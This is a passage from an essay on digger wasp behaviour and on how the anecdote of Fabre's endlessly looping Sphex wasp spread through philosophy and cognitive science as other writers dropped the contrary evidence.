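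### Rivals, parasites and missing prey

Something may also have got into the burrow. According to the Encyclopedia of Life, great golden diggers often nest close together and may even share a nest, but two females that meet inside will fight. A wasp hauling a katydid is badly placed to fight, so it makes sense for her to check first whether another wasp is inside.

Parasitic flies are a less convincing reason for a second look, since they go for prey left outside. But a threat can evidently appear within seconds. In the *Waarnemingen*, a marked wasp called R took a caterpillar into her nest, came up five seconds later to find a parasitic fly on the rim, and chased it away.

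Some wasps do almost the reverse of what the Sphex does and never leave their prey unattended. In *Interesting Behaviour of Solitary Wasp, Cerceris arenaria*, Scott watched a colony of weevil-hunting wasps behind her house and reported that they never let go of a weevil before dragging it into the nest. If a wasp has to release her weevil even briefly, she discards it. Scott guessed that this guards against parasites reaching the weevil in the meantime.

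Brockmann's test gives a reason to doubt that the repeated visit is mainly a response to intruders. For many of the wasps, the prey's position determined whether they went down again. But the risk that something has entered the burrow depends on how long the wasp has been away and what other animals are nearby, and very little on whether her prey is in its usual place or two centimetres from the entrance on the other side. The wasps may be using displaced prey as a rough sign that something has disturbed the nest, in which case another look would be sensible. If not, the wasp's need to get back into position to pull the prey explains the result better.

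Prey also goes missing without an experimenter's interference. Brockmann listed six natural reasons why it may be gone when the wasp comes out of her burrow, and Teschner saw caterpillars slide down sandy slopes. A wasp that has had to search for her prey at the bottom of a slope may have left her burrow open for some time. Inspecting it again could then be useful, even if the same response may waste time when the prey has moved only a few centimetres.

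### The price of one more look

Each visit leaves the prey alone, usually for 10 to 20 seconds according to Brockmann's sparrow study. She watched three nesting sites, and at one of them, in Minnesota, house sparrows took 79 katydids between 8 and 27 July, a quarter of all the prey the wasps caught. Most thefts happened before the wasp reached her nest. The sparrows took 46 katydids by flying at wasps in the air and 25 by chasing them through shrubs. They picked up only six from the ground outside burrows while the wasps were below. Since 79 thefts were a quarter of the total, the wasps caught about 316 katydids and lost roughly 2 per cent of them during the visit itself. Brockmann saw no thefts at her Michigan site.

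Losses can be heavier. *Avian kleptoparasitism of the digger wasp Sphex pensylvanicus* (2009) reports that birds, mostly sparrows, intercepted 244 of 697 deliveries by a related wasp in a mown field in the summer of 2008. This figure counts thefts at any point during a delivery, so it does not measure the specific risk of leaving prey at the nest entrance.

Whether another visit pays depends on four quantities. Let *p* be the chance that the burrow has become unsafe since the wasp last looked, and *B* the work she loses if a brood cell fails. Let *t* be the time the visit takes, *q* the chance that she loses the prey while she is below, and *F* the work of catching a replacement. If a look always reveals the trouble in time, another visit is worth making when

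*p* × *B* > *t* + *q* × *F*.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a brood cell takes 600 minutes of work and a katydid takes 60. A visit takes 0.25 minutes, and the wasp has a 1 in 200 chance of losing the katydid during it. On average, she therefore loses 0.25 + 60/200 = 0.55 minutes per visit.

Suppose she has been away hunting for an hour, and there is a 1 in 50 chance that the burrow has become unsafe. Looking inside saves her 600/50 = 12 minutes on average, about twenty times as much time as she loses by looking. If someone then moves her katydid, she may be away from the burrow for only half a minute, which is 1/120 of an hour. If the danger builds up steadily, the chance of new trouble is only 1 in 6,000, and another look saves her 0.1 minutes on average. She still loses 0.55 minutes by looking, so going down again leaves her 0.45 minutes, or 27 seconds, worse off.

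With these numbers, the repeated visit is a mistake that wastes very little time. If prey moves by accident in one delivery out of twenty, a wasp that always makes one more visit loses an average of 1.35 seconds per delivery compared with a wasp that knows when to skip it. Natural selection against the extra visit would be weak, particularly if wasps that could skip it sometimes skipped one they needed. Forty unnecessary visits would take a wasp 18 minutes, but few wasps ever meet an experimenter who moves their prey that many times.

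Whether the repeated visit is worthwhile depends on the risks of theft and intrusion. If the risk of theft during a visit is 2 per cent, roughly what it was at the Minnesota site, the wasp loses an average of about a minute and a half per visit. The visit after an hour's hunting is still worthwhile, but the repeated visit becomes even less so. If there are enough rivals that the chance of one entering within half a minute exceeds about 1 in 1,100, the repeated visit is worthwhile even with the original time loss. So if the visit guards against intruders and wasps adjust it to the danger, they should repeat it more in crowded colonies and less where birds take prey from the ground.

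### Whether the wasp knows why she checks

These explanations make the repeated visit weaker evidence that the wasp is mindless. She may need the second visit to get into position, and in a crowded colony it may sometimes save her brood. Even when the visit wastes time, a rule of always going down can survive because skipping the visit would save so little.

None of this is evidence that the wasp understands what her habit is for. Natural selection can preserve a useful habit in an animal that doesn't know its purpose. People can also follow useful habits without understanding them. A pilot who restarts a checklist after an interruption may know which mistakes this prevents, or may do it because the manual requires it, and an observer would see the same behavior either way. Brockmann had good reason to look for an adaptive explanation of the repetition, but such an explanation would account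 for why wasps have the habit whether or not they understand its purpose.

Brockmann's suggestion that the repeated visit helps prevent jams also makes the wasps that broke the loop harder to interpret. The ten that skipped the visit look clever if it is pointless after the first time, but if it prevents jams, they may have been taking a risk while the twelve that kept going down were being careful. An observer could test this by comparing how often prey gets stuck when a wasp takes it straight in and when she goes down first. If there is no difference, preventing jams is not a good reason for going down again.

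To test whether the wasp understands why she checks the burrow, an experimenter would have to vary the reason for checking while treating the prey the same way in every trial. The experimenter could move the prey the same distance each time and let a rival enter some burrows but not others while the wasp watched. If she went down again mainly when she had seen a rival enter, she would be responding to the danger. She might still be following an inherited rule about rivals, so the next test would need a threat that wasps do not normally meet, such as a pebble dropped down the shaft.

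## Other evidence of rigidity and flexibility in digger wasps

The cricket test covers only a few seconds of a digger wasp's day. A wasp that re-enters her burrow for the twentieth time might still be adaptable when she feeds her larvae or deals with parasites. Biologists have also interfered at other points in the nesting cycle, and some have watched the same colonies for years. They saw some behavior that looks cleverer than anything in the Sphex story and some that looks much more stupid.

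### Checking on the larva

Baerends could make his wasps repeat the inspection visit up to twenty times, but he also studied how females of the same species feed their young. As Keijzer describes it, the wasp works at each nest in three phases. She digs the burrow, puts in one caterpillar, lays an egg, closes the entrance temporarily and turns to another nest. A day or more later she returns without prey, goes in, and then fetches one or two caterpillars. After another day she again enters without prey, then fetches three or more caterpillars and closes the nest for good.

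Biologists also call these empty-handed trips inspections, but they differ from the inspection in the cricket test, when the prey is already lying at the door, so "brood check" is a clearer name. Baerends gave the wasps plaster nests, which let him count the caterpillars inside and change their number. How much a wasp brought after a check depended on how far the larva had grown and how many caterpillars she had found. A single check affected her deliveries for the rest of that day and even the next.

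Baerends's result is better evidence of what a visit is for than any we have about the visit in the cricket test. A wasp that simply brought a set number of caterpillars would have ignored the changes he made. She does not need to know that larvae starve, since a rule such as "the emptier the cell, the more to bring" would produce the same behaviour. But that rule would require information about the cell, which she gets by going in.

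In *Deconstructing the nesting cycle of a progressive provisioning wasp*, Oi, Moreno-Medina and colleagues (2026) tested brood checks in *Ammophila pubescens*, which also feeds its larvae in instalments. They offered a paralysed caterpillar to 277 wasps on two heaths in Dorset, at different moments in the nesting cycle. Just before a brood check, 22 of 25 wasps refused it, but just after one, often less than a minute later, 21 of 25 took it.

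Oi and colleagues concluded that the wasp's response depends on what she learns inside the nest. But they did not alter the nests' contents, so they would have got the same numbers if going in made a wasp ready to accept prey whatever she found there. Baerends did alter the contents, and his result makes their conclusion more likely. Oi and colleagues also compared gene activity in the brains of 34 wasps and found more activity in genes linked to learning and memory in those collected during brood checks. However, only four of the 34 were making a brood check, and gene activity cannot show what a wasp has learned.

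The same experiment also produced a response like those Fabre described. All 93 wasps that were just starting to dig refused the caterpillar, while 30 of the 33 that had finished their burrows took it and laid an egg on it. A digging wasp that refuses the caterpillar will have to hunt for one later, so her refusal looks like the result of a fixed sequence. But she has nowhere to put a caterpillar yet, and one left outside may attract thieves and parasites.

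### Keeping track of several nests

A wasp that feeds several larvae in instalments has to find each nest again and decide which to visit next. In a 2025 *Current Biology* paper, Jeremy Field, Charlie Savill and William Foster studied how *A. pubescens* does this on heathland in Surrey, where females dig in bare sand among hundreds of one another's burrows. *Wasp Mothers Juggle Nests with Memory That Rivals Human Scheduling*, from Neuroscience News, reprints their abstract and gives the main figures. A female may have up to nine nests at once, each with one larva. Of 1,293 food deliveries, only 1.5 per cent went to other females' nests.

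Mothers generally feed their larvae in order of age, which makes it less likely that any will starve. They fed out of order more often when they had more larvae to choose from, or when a death had changed the sequence. If a mother finds a larva dead, she lays a new egg and moves that nest to the end of the feeding order.

The researchers also swapped caterpillars while mothers were stocking their burrows, so that some larvae started with a larger meal. The mothers waited longer before bringing those larvae more food and used the delay to start other offspring. According to the abstract, they based this decision on checking the larva again, not on remembering the size of the first caterpillar. Mothers relied on memory when another check would have exposed the larva to parasites and checked when the risk was lower, so they were not entering the burrow merely because it was the next step in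 a routine.

As Field said, it is unknown how she keeps the nests in order. A person would do it by recalling what they had done, but a wasp might manage with less if her memory of each nest faded with time and she went to the one whose memory had faded most. She would then visit older nests first without any idea of dates or ages, and a nest where she had just replaced a dead larva would move to the end of the order without her deciding to put it there. Even so, she would be keeping separate information about several places for days and usually acting on it correctly.

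Most digger wasps never face this problem. Rosenheim (2025) notes that biologists have documented feeding in instalments in only a handful of *Ammophila* species. Digger wasps more commonly bring all the food in one period of hunting, usually before the egg hatches. Fabre's yellow-winged Sphex does this and never sees her larvae, so we can't infer what she can remember from what *A. pubescens* can.

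### Cutting losses after a parasite gets in

*Ammophila dysmica*, which lives in California's Sierra Nevada, usually gives each larva one or two caterpillars. For *A solitary ground-nesting wasp truncates its parental investment*, Rosenheim (2021) watched these wasps over six summers between 1983 and 1991 to find out what determines the number. A wasp almost always added a second caterpillar if the first weighed less than 0.15 grams, and almost never did if it weighed more than 0.20 grams. Daughters, which grow larger than sons, were more likely to get two. Cells with one caterpillar were the same size as cells with two, so the wasps did not seem to settle the number when they dug.

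Parasites also affected whether a wasp added a second caterpillar to her nest. The main parasite is a small wasp, *Argochrysis armilla*, that watches a nest for hours or days and slips in while the owner is putting her caterpillar in place. Its larvae eat the food and usually kill the owner's larva. Owners added a second caterpillar to 27 of 85 nests (32 per cent) when no parasite had got in during the first delivery, but to only 4 of 34 (12 per cent) when one had. Catching a caterpillar took most of a day's hunting on average, so a wasp that stops after one saves a lot of work.

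Rosenheim observed these nests and did not assign parasites to them at random, so something else could have produced the difference. Wasps tend to stop after one caterpillar when it is large, and a large caterpillar might also be easier for a parasite to spot. He checked 27 nests for this and found no sign that parasites entered more often when the caterpillar was heavier. He also saw owners attack a parasite or start clearing out the nest in 19 of the 31 cases in which one got in, so they could notice an intruder at least some of the time.

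Of the 30 entered nests that got no second caterpillar, the wasps then gave 24 a full final closure, which takes about half an hour, and firmly packed the entrances of the other six. This looks much less sensible than what they had done before, because almost every nest that *Argochrysis* had entered was parasitised and most of the work therefore protected the parasite's young. Similarly, Fabre's wasp sealed a burrow he had emptied.

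Rosenheim suggests that the wasp can't be sure whether a parasite has laid in her nest, and his counts support this. Besides the 19 cases above, owners reacted to a parasite in 10 of the 70 deliveries in which none got in. So when a wasp reacted, there was about a one in three chance (10 in 29) that her nest was still free of parasites. That chance makes it worth spending half an hour to protect a caterpillar that took about nine hours to catch, but spending another nine hours catching a second one is much harder to justify. A wasp that stops hunting but still closes the nest may therefore be right to do both.

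Wasps' ability to recognise a parasite has limits. Rosenheim cites an experiment by Field and Brace on *A. pubescens*, in which mothers did not recognise the newly laid larvae of a parasitic fly. A day later, after the larvae had had time to kill the wasp's egg, the mothers recognised that the nest had failed and abandoned it. A biologist who watched only the first day would have concluded that the wasps could not respond to parasites at all.

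### Pebbles and missing soil

Nest closing also varies. Some *Ammophila* females hold a pebble in their jaws and pound the soil over the closed entrance. The Peckhams described this in 1898 as the intelligent use of an improvised tool, while later writers called it plain instinct. Brockmann compared the closing behaviour of dozens of species in *Tool Use in Digger Wasps* and found that many related wasps press stones into the soil with their jaws, though only some *Ammophila* pound with them. The pounding therefore looks like a variation on a widespread habit rather than the invention of a clever individual.

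Brockmann also observed how great golden diggers respond to a shortage of soil. A wasp usually fills her burrow from the mound she threw out while digging it. If rain or a neighbour's use of the soil has left too little, she may dig a second hole nearby and use the soil from that. She may have inherited this response too, but because it addresses a particular shortage, it is better evidence of how well she adjusts to circumstances than her use of a pebble, which looks more like human toolmaking.

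### Katydids at a closed door

The most striking case of rigidity comes from Woodstock College in Maryland, where great black wasps (*Sphex pensylvanicus*) nested in the stone wall of a greenhouse. E. G. Reinhard and J. A. Frisch, a Jesuit priest, plugged three of the burrows. Five days later they found a heap of 252 katydids on the floor. Each wasp had carried an average of 84, or nearly seventeen a day, to a burrow she could not enter. Frisch called the heap "a monument to the wasp's stupidity" as well as to her skill in hunting.

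Lechner (2022), in *The Stubborn Tenacity of Female Sphex pensylvanicus*, quotes both men's accounts, which appeared in 1929 and 1938. Frisch also wrote that the wasps often dropped a katydid while trying to land on the wall, and that he never saw one try to recover it. Rigley and Hayes reported the same of wasps nesting in a riverbank in 1977. Abandoning a dropped katydid may have done the Woodstock wasps little harm, since they could evidently catch another within the hour. It is harder to explain why they brought dozens of katydids to a plugged hole. Nobody watched them during those five days, so it is unknown whether the three wasps contributed equally to the heap or whether any of them tried to dig round the plug.

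Lechner spent fifteen years watching wasps of the same species behind a retaining wall at his home in Sioux City, Iowa. He recorded 161 katydid deliveries. He had blocked the wasp's way in for 91 of them, and in 56 of those he managed to take the katydid from her. He then held it out to her in his fingers, head forward. Three wasps flew off, and six approached briefly and then left. In the other 47 cases the wasp tried hard to get it back. She would land on his hand, straddle the katydid, seize its antennae and beat her wings until she tore it loose. If he had unblocked the wall by then, she usually flew straight in.

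One wasp got her katydid back from Lechner twice while the entrance stayed blocked, and gave up only after he took it a third time. Lechner did not accept that such animals were stupid. His results do show that great black wasps don't always abandon prey they have lost hold of, since several went down to the ground to fetch it.

Lechner's observations don't refute the Woodstock result, because the two tests were quite different. Reinhard and Frisch left the wasps alone with a plugged burrow, while Lechner stood beside them and offered the prey back. Lechner makes this point and adds that he too might have found hundreds of katydids below the wall if he had only blocked the holes and walked away. He couldn't try it, because the colony had died out after 2017.

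A wasp can also try hard to recover her prey without finding a way round an obstacle. A marked wasp called Brown struggled with the rags in her entrance for 5 minutes and 39 seconds, flew off past two houses with her katydid, came back about a minute later and struggled for another 78 seconds. Lechner admired her tenacity, but Frisch might have seen the same behaviour as proof of his opinion. It fits either description, and it would take longer observation to find out whether she ever did something else, such as dig a new burrow.

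### Fighting over a shared nest

Two great golden digger wasps sometimes stock the same nest, and they fight when they meet there. Dawkins and Brockmann (1980), in *Do Digger Wasps Commit the Concorde Fallacy?*, used these fights to study what a nest is worth to a wasp. The Concorde fallacy is the mistake of investing more in a project because one has already invested a lot in it, regardless of the likely return. Coleman and Gross (1991) trace the name to a comparison with the British government's spending on the Concorde airliner.

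Shared nests are a good way to test this. Suppose one wasp brought four katydids to a nest and her rival brought one. The winner gets all five, so the nest is worth the same to both, and how much each has already brought should not affect how hard she fights. Dawkins and Brockmann counted katydids to measure each wasp's investment. The wasps appeared to commit the fallacy. According to Fagerström's (1982) summary in *Maternal Investment, Female Rivalry, and a Fallacy*, the wasp that had invested least was the most likely to give up.

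This behavior could make sense if a wasp can keep some record of her own deliveries but can't tell how many katydids are in the dark cell. Her own deliveries would then be the best guide she has to what the nest is worth, and an accurate one unless a rival has also been adding prey. Fabre suspected the yellow-winged Sphex of going by her own hunting trips in the same way.

Past effort and future reward are also hard to separate in most animals because, as Curio (1987) pointed out, the two usually rise together as a task nears completion. A researcher has to uncouple them to learn which one the animal responds to. Comparing two wasps in one nest partly does this, because the contents are the same for both. But a stronger wasp might both catch more prey and win more fights. Adding katydids to a nest by hand would be a more direct test, since it would raise the nest's value without adding to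 either wasp's past work. Baerends did much the same with his plaster nests, and his wasps responded to food they had not brought.

*A. pubescens* females sometimes replace the egg in another female's nest with their own, and the owner may replace it in turn. Field, Savill and Foster (2023), in *Brood parasites that care*, recorded up to eight such exchanges at a nest. Each exchange leaves a wasp with her own egg in the nest, at least until her rival returns, so she gains something each time even though the repetition can look like a mechanical loop.

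### Adaptable in one task and fixed in another

Baerends' wasps are the clearest case of rigidity and flexibility in one species. A wasp could adjust her deliveries for two days based on one brood check, but she would also go back down an open burrow twenty times because her caterpillar had been moved. One possible reason is that the two mistakes have such different consequences. Larvae vary in how much they have eaten, and a mother that ignored this would starve some and waste food on others. When a caterpillar is displaced, she loses a few seconds. Natural selection would then favour attention to the larva much more strongly than an ability to stop the repetition quickly in the cricket test. This explains the heap at Woodstock less easily, because those wasps wasted days of work. It could still apply if blocked burrows are so rare in nature that selection has hardly acted on the response.

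Brockmann came to a similar view of the great golden digger wasp. Many of her wasps never broke the loop in the cricket test, but she wrote, in a passage Keijzer quotes, that "the versatility of individuals extended to all phases of their behavior". She was referring to where they hunted, what they caught and how they got it into the cell. Keijzer also cites the zoologist Donald Griffin for the point that a wasp stuck in the loop is no evidence that insect behaviour in general is fixed. The same caution applies to evidence of flexibility, since a wasp that remembers nine nests may still carry katydids to a plugged hole.

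No single test can measure "insect intelligence", because a species that does well on one task may not do well on others. *Ammophila sabulosa* breaks the loop in the cricket test much sooner than *A. adriaansei*, so by that measure it is the more intelligent of the two. But Oi and colleagues give *A. sabulosa* as an example of a species that does not return to feed its growing larvae. *A. adriaansei* does return, and it keeps track of what several larvae need.

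## How the counterevidence dropped out of the story

By 1905, readers of popular natural history could find both outcomes of the cricket test in books by Fabre and the Peckhams. By the 1980s, philosophers and cognitive scientists were writing as if the only result had been the wasp that went down forty times. The contrary results disappeared in stages as each writer summarised an earlier one, and Keijzer traced most of the stages through their references.

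### Two results in one paragraph

Fabre's own counterexample was the first to drop out. Keijzer found that later writers, including the naturalist George Romanes in 1886 and the psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan in 1900, generally described the trial without mentioning the clever colony. But Morgan also reported the Peckhams' wasp, so his readers still learned of a contrary case. In the late 1920s the psychologists William McDougall and Edwin Boring cited both Fabre and the Peckhams and treated the fixity of insect behaviour as an open question.

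Fabre had found both outcomes in a single species, which suggested that its members differ. Contrasting his persistent wasps with the Peckhams' wasp obscured this, because the difference could then look like one between a French species and an American one, or between a believer in fixed instincts and two Darwinists.

The version that mattered most for later writers appeared in 1931 in *The science of life*, which the novelist H. G. Wells, the biologist Julian Huxley and Wells's son George Philip wrote to condense biology for the general reader. They admitted in their introduction that H. G. Wells was the least well equipped scientifically, and they asked readers to use the book's judgements to form their own instead of accepting them.

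They gave a reader some means of doing so in the case of the wasp. In a passage that Keijzer reprints, they named Fabre, described his forty displacements and compared the wasp's acts to cog-wheels, each of which sets the next one going and permits no variation. They added that the Peckhams had repeated the experiment with an American Sphex, who "was not quite so automatic" and eventually dragged her prey straight in. That result fits badly with the cog-wheel comparison, and they left out Fabre's clever colony, but anyone who finished the paragraph knew that not every wasp had persisted.

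### Wooldridge's version

Dean Wooldridge, an engineer, co-founded the aerospace company Ramo-Wooldridge Corporation in 1953 and turned to science and writing in 1962. In 1963 he published *The Machinery of the Brain*, an introduction to recent brain research. Keijzer began his search with this book because the cognitive scientists who told the wasp story all relied on Wooldridge, directly or indirectly. Wooldridge did not say where he had found the story, but his general references at the end of the chapter include *The science of life*, and the wording leaves little doubt that this was his source.

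| | Wells, Huxley and Wells, 1931 | Wooldridge, 1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Who moved the cricket | Fabre | No name given |
| Why the wasp goes in | "apparently to see that all is well" | "to see that all is well" |
| What she fails to do | She "never thought of pulling the cricket straight in" | She "never thinks of pulling the cricket straight in" |
| Contrary result | The Peckhams' American wasp | None |
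| Comparison | Cog-wheels | Computer subroutines |

The change of tense turned a report about one insect into a rule about "the wasp Sphex". Wooldridge mentioned that the procedure was repeated forty times "on one occasion", but he offered this as an example of what the wasp always does.

The missing "apparently" matters too, although Keijzer does not remark on it. Fabre was never sure why the wasp goes down alone, and *The science of life* kept some of his doubt. Wooldridge stated the purpose as a fact and called the repeated visit "a final check", which makes the wasp look foolish for going down again.

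Keijzer stresses two other effects of Wooldridge's version. It introduced people who worked on control systems, computing and models of the brain to an anecdote that naturalists already knew. Few of these new readers knew much about insects or had reason to read about them. Wooldridge's version also left out Fabre's name, so readers who became curious had nothing to look up.

Wooldridge thought any computer scientist would find the routine familiar. He wrote that it had "the earmarks of a set of subroutines recorded in the permanent memory" of a computer. A subroutine is a stored block of instructions that a program runs whenever certain conditions arise. In his comparison, what the wasp senses supplies those conditions, so finding the cricket at the threshold triggers the visit each time the cricket is moved back there. He used the comparison to argue that mechanical processes can produce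 intelligence, including human intelligence.

The two texts show that Wooldridge left out the Peckhams, but not why. Keijzer suggests that the likeness to a computer routine impressed him so much that he ignored the evidence against it. The comparison did not depend on endless repetition, though. A programmer could easily add an instruction to skip the check after the fifth return, and the program would be just as mechanical. Wooldridge could therefore have kept the American wasp without much harm to his argument about brains, but he would have spoiled the contrast that makes the passage memorable, between a creature that seems thoughtful and one that anybody can restart for ever. He may also have been working from incomplete notes.

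### Quotation and repetition

Wooldridge, an engineer, reprinted the passage in *Mechanical Man* (1968) with three small changes of wording. The two men who made the wasp famous, Dennett and Hofstadter, both relied on this one paragraph, but their sources may seem separate because Dennett quoted the 1963 book and Hofstadter the 1968 one.

Dennett first used Wooldridge's passage in a 1973 essay. He quoted it in full in *Elbow Room* (1984), and it appeared again in his 1998 collection *Brainchildren*. In *Freedom Evolves* (2003), he still described insects' routines as "relatively rigid and tropistic (or sphexish ...)". Hofstadter called the passage "one of my favorite passages" and used it to introduce the question of which kinds of objects have concepts stored inside them. Both quoted Wooldridge accurately, and so passed on his omissions. They had consulted the source they quoted, as a long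 quotation with a page number suggests, but it was a popular book on the brain by a man who had never studied wasps.

During the same years, biologists were publishing evidence against the story. Teschner had published his comparison of species four years before Wooldridge's book. In 1971, two years before Dennett's essay, the zoologist Steiner tested another hunting wasp, *Liris nigra*, in unusual situations and concluded that scientists had overestimated how fixed its acts and their order were. Brockmann's trials with thirty-one wasps appeared a year after *Elbow Room*. A philosopher who asked an entomologist about the Sphex story after 1959 could have heard that it was doubtful.

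Keijzer lists eleven works in philosophy and cognitive science, published between 1988 and 2007, that repeat the story. Some went further than Wooldridge. The philosopher Kim Sterelny wrote in 1990 that Sphex has "a single, invariable behaviour pattern", generalizing from a failure in one test to the whole animal. In 1999 Achim Stephan added that the wasps neither mind nor remember and that "there is no learning", although Wooldridge had not mentioned learning. David Fogel, writing in an engineering journal in 2000, compared the wasp to a calculator adding ten and ten. None of these claims follows from one wasp's forty visits, and Baerends's work on brood checks already counted against Stephan's.

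Keijzer had raised doubts about the story in a 2001 book, and at least two of the writers on his list knew of them. Albert Newen and Andreas Bartels used the wasp in 2007 to illustrate the difference between cognitive and noncognitive information. In a footnote, they cited Keijzer's book and acknowledged that recent work cast doubt on whether the wasp's behaviour was a rigid program. But they thought that even if the example failed, "the general idea is clear enough".

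Newen and Bartels had a point, since an invented animal can illustrate a distinction as well as a real one can. But a reader who wants to know whether any real animal lacks cognition needs a true example, and Newen and Bartels had kept one they knew was in doubt. Keijzer asked whether writers on cognition should look for examples that fit their theories or develop theories that deal with what biologists have found.

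In *The Human Stain*, an essay published before Keijzer's 2013 study, Lyon and Keijzer called the Sphex example a caricature and argued that it had given cognitive scientists an excuse to ignore simple organisms and study mainly human beings. One anecdote can hardly have steered a whole discipline, and researchers interested in language or reasoning had other grounds for starting with people. But the story may have made that choice easier to defend, since there is less reason to study insect minds if one already believes that there is nothing in them.

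### How far the story spread

In August 2009 Keijzer searched Google for "Sphex" together with "Dennett" or "Hofstadter" and got 967 pages. Many carried the same text as Wikipedia, whose article on digger wasps at the time described Sphex as "never able to escape from its programmed sequence of behaviors". The number of pages is therefore a poor measure of how many people had written about the wasp independently.

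The philosopher Kåre Letrud (2020) used Google Scholar searches from May 2019 to estimate more carefully how common the story was in academic writing. *Acquiesced and unrefuted*, Letrud's thesis on errors that spread through scholarly publications, reports about 404 citations of Wooldridge's two books, but only 59 of the citing works contained the word "Sphex". A search for words beginning with "sphexish" produced 72 results, about twenty of them peer-reviewed articles that repeated the claim. Letrud suspected that there were well under a hundred such articles in total.

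That number is small compared with the 524 peer-reviewed articles in which Letrud and a colleague found versions of the "learning pyramid", Letrud's main example. The pyramid ranks how much people remember from reading, listening and doing, and there is no good evidence for it. The Sphex story became influential more because of who told it than because of how many people did. The searches would also have missed some retellings, since an author can describe the wasp without citing Wooldridge or using Hofstadter's adjective.

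### Unchecked claims and false ones

Letrud calls the story a scientific myth, meaning a factual claim that scholarly publications spread far more widely than the evidence warrants. Unlike a myth in the usual sense, it may be true. Letrud imagines some medical teachers who notice that students in group work fall into opposite pairs, such as freeloaders and front-runners. They publish a tentative theory based on a few anecdotes, and others cite it for years as established fact. Even if a later study confirmed the theory, the people who had cited it would have had no good reason to believe it at the time.

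Keijzer's history shows that the retellings of the Sphex story were not independent. Every author who mentions the forty repeats is reporting the same trial with one wasp, so the later retellings add no evidence. The history also shows that the contrary result appeared in the same paragraph that Wooldridge seems to have worked from.

But this history alone does not show that the claim was wrong. The case against it rests on the wasps that broke the loop. If all thirty-one of Brockmann's wasps had persisted to the end, the story would have been much better supported, even though the philosophers had been no more careful. Keijzer's list is also limited as evidence about philosophers in general, because he collected authors who used the story. Anyone who came across it, doubted it and left it out would not be on the list.

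### Two explanations of its appeal

Ignorance explains much of the story's spread after 1963, since most readers of Wooldridge, Dennett or Hofstadter didn't know that another result existed. It doesn't explain why Wooldridge told the story, if he read to the end of his source, or why Newen and Bartels did. Keijzer therefore proposed two further reasons why people keep telling it, and presented both as hypotheses.

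One reason the counterevidence dropped out is that the story suits opposite views of the mind. Dualists hold that the mind is something more than matter. Fabre, whom Keijzer counts among them, could use the wasp to argue that insects have only instinct and that real mentality is rare, perhaps confined to human beings. A materialist can use the same wasp to argue that if a mechanism lies behind her apparent intelligence, a more complicated one may lie behind ours. Neither side has much reason to challenge a story that supports its view.

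This would explain why philosophical opponents left the story alone, but the explanation is weaker for materialists, who think that flexible behaviour has a mechanism too and so don't need the wasp to be stupid. For them, the endless loop only makes the mechanism easier to see. Keijzer's hypothesis would gain support if writers with no stake in the argument had been more willing to check the facts. Biologists did check them, but they also had the training and access to wasps, so their example doesn't settle whether having no stake made the difference.

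His other explanation concerns how people distinguish agents, which appear to act of their own accord, from mere things. Psychologists have found that even simple moving displays can give people an impression of agency without any deliberate reasoning. Keijzer cites a 2003 experiment by Justin Barrett and Amanda Johnson in which participants could control such a display and start it whenever they liked. Displays that usually looked animate no longer did once participants controlled them.

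Keijzer sees the same switch in the Sphex story. The wasp seems to act on her own until the experimenter finds he can send her down the burrow whenever he wants, and then she begins to look like a device with a button. Keijzer compares the effect to what ethologists call a superstimulus, an exaggerated signal that an animal finds harder to resist than the natural one. He suggests that an animal wholly under someone's control is an exaggerated case of something that lacks agency.

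The experiment supports only part of this. Its participants controlled a display themselves, while readers of the Sphex story learn that somebody else once controlled a wasp. Keijzer acknowledged many differences between the two cases. Even if readers do react as he supposes, the story might spread for other reasons, such as its brevity or the comedy of a wasp being fooled forty times. A psychologist could test the idea by giving some readers Wooldridge's passage and others a version in which the wasp takes the cricket in on the fifth attempt, then asking both groups how far the wasp seemed to act for herself. The psychologist could also measure how willing readers are to retell each version, which is what Keijzer wanted to explain.

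### Corrections and retellings since 2013

Dennett had changed his account by the end of 2013. In a blog post that December, the philosopher Edward Feser (2013) reported that Dennett, in his new book *Intuition Pumps and Other Tools for Thinking*, called the standard version oversimplified and the wasp less stupid than legend has it. Feser accepted the correction but thought "sphexishness" was still a useful label for canned routines that can at best imitate intelligence, whether or not the wasp's behaviour is one of them.

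The adjective "sphexish" can be used without the wasp story, but people who look it up are likely to find the old version. World Wide Words, a website on the English language, explains the word with a wasp that repeats the same steps "no matter how many times the cricket was moved". The story also appears in lighter writing, such as Philosophy Now's *Wasps on Autopilot*, where the essayist wonders whether the wasp, while scientists taunt her, might be thinking about what it is like to have two legs and no waist.

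A published correction may do little to stop an error. In *Affirmative citation bias in scientific myth debunking*, Letrud and Hernes (2019) listed the looping wasp among entrenched misconceptions, citing Keijzer, and then studied how papers cited critics of another, the Hawthorne effect. This is the supposed tendency of people to change their behaviour because they know they are being watched. It is named after studies of factory workers in the 1920s and 1930s, but later reanalyses of the data found little or no sign of it. Letrud and Hernes examined 613 papers that cited at least one of three articles criticising the effect. Of those papers, 468 treated the effect as real, 105 were neutral and 40 rejected it. Of the 468, 404 cited the critical article as if it supported the effect.

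The figures cannot be applied to the Sphex story. The Hawthorne effect is a routine worry in research on people, so authors often mention it in passing when they describe their methods, and may cite a critic without reading the article closely, whereas few papers need to mention wasps. Letrud and Hernes also pointed out that scholars persuaded by a critique may stop mentioning the subject, so citation counts would miss them. Some philosophers may have stopped mentioning the wasp after reading Keijzer. Sorting the papers that cite Keijzer in the same way that Letrud and Hernes sorted theirs would at least show whether any authors have used his study to support the story it criticises.

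Teachers also still use Fabre's trial. NC State University's *Case Study*, a web page for students that was still available in May 2026, presents it as a classic experiment that "clearly illustrates the character of innate behavior". The page quotes Fabre up to the point where his patience runs out and leaves out the colony he tested next. It also attributes the trial to the Languedocian Sphex, though Fabre described the forty repeats in his chapter on the yellow-winged species. The wasp on the page digs before she hunts and stores more than one insect, which doesn't fit the Languedocian species either.

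In other respects the page is better than Wooldridge's account. It names Fabre, and it describes the trip below as a chance for the wasp to turn round, without claiming that she is checking for anything. It proposes a definite trigger, the sight of prey within reach of the entrance, which fits Brockmann's finding that wasps always pulled in prey left in its usual place. It also mentions a related species in which some wasps keep repeating the visit, some abandon the nest and some drag the prey straight in. The page misspells the species' name, but it is probably the great golden digger, in which Brockmann recorded much the same three outcomes. A student who reads the page will learn that some wasps adapt when an experimenter moves their prey, but will probably assume that Fabre's wasps never did.

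## What Hofstadter and Dennett made of the wasp

Hofstadter used the wasp to explore what people find missing in a machine when they call it mindless. Dennett used it in defending the view that human beings are physical mechanisms but still free and responsible. The trials that Wooldridge left out weaken the arguments that depend on how real wasps behave, but the others would work just as well with an invented animal.

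### Sphexishness as a failure to notice

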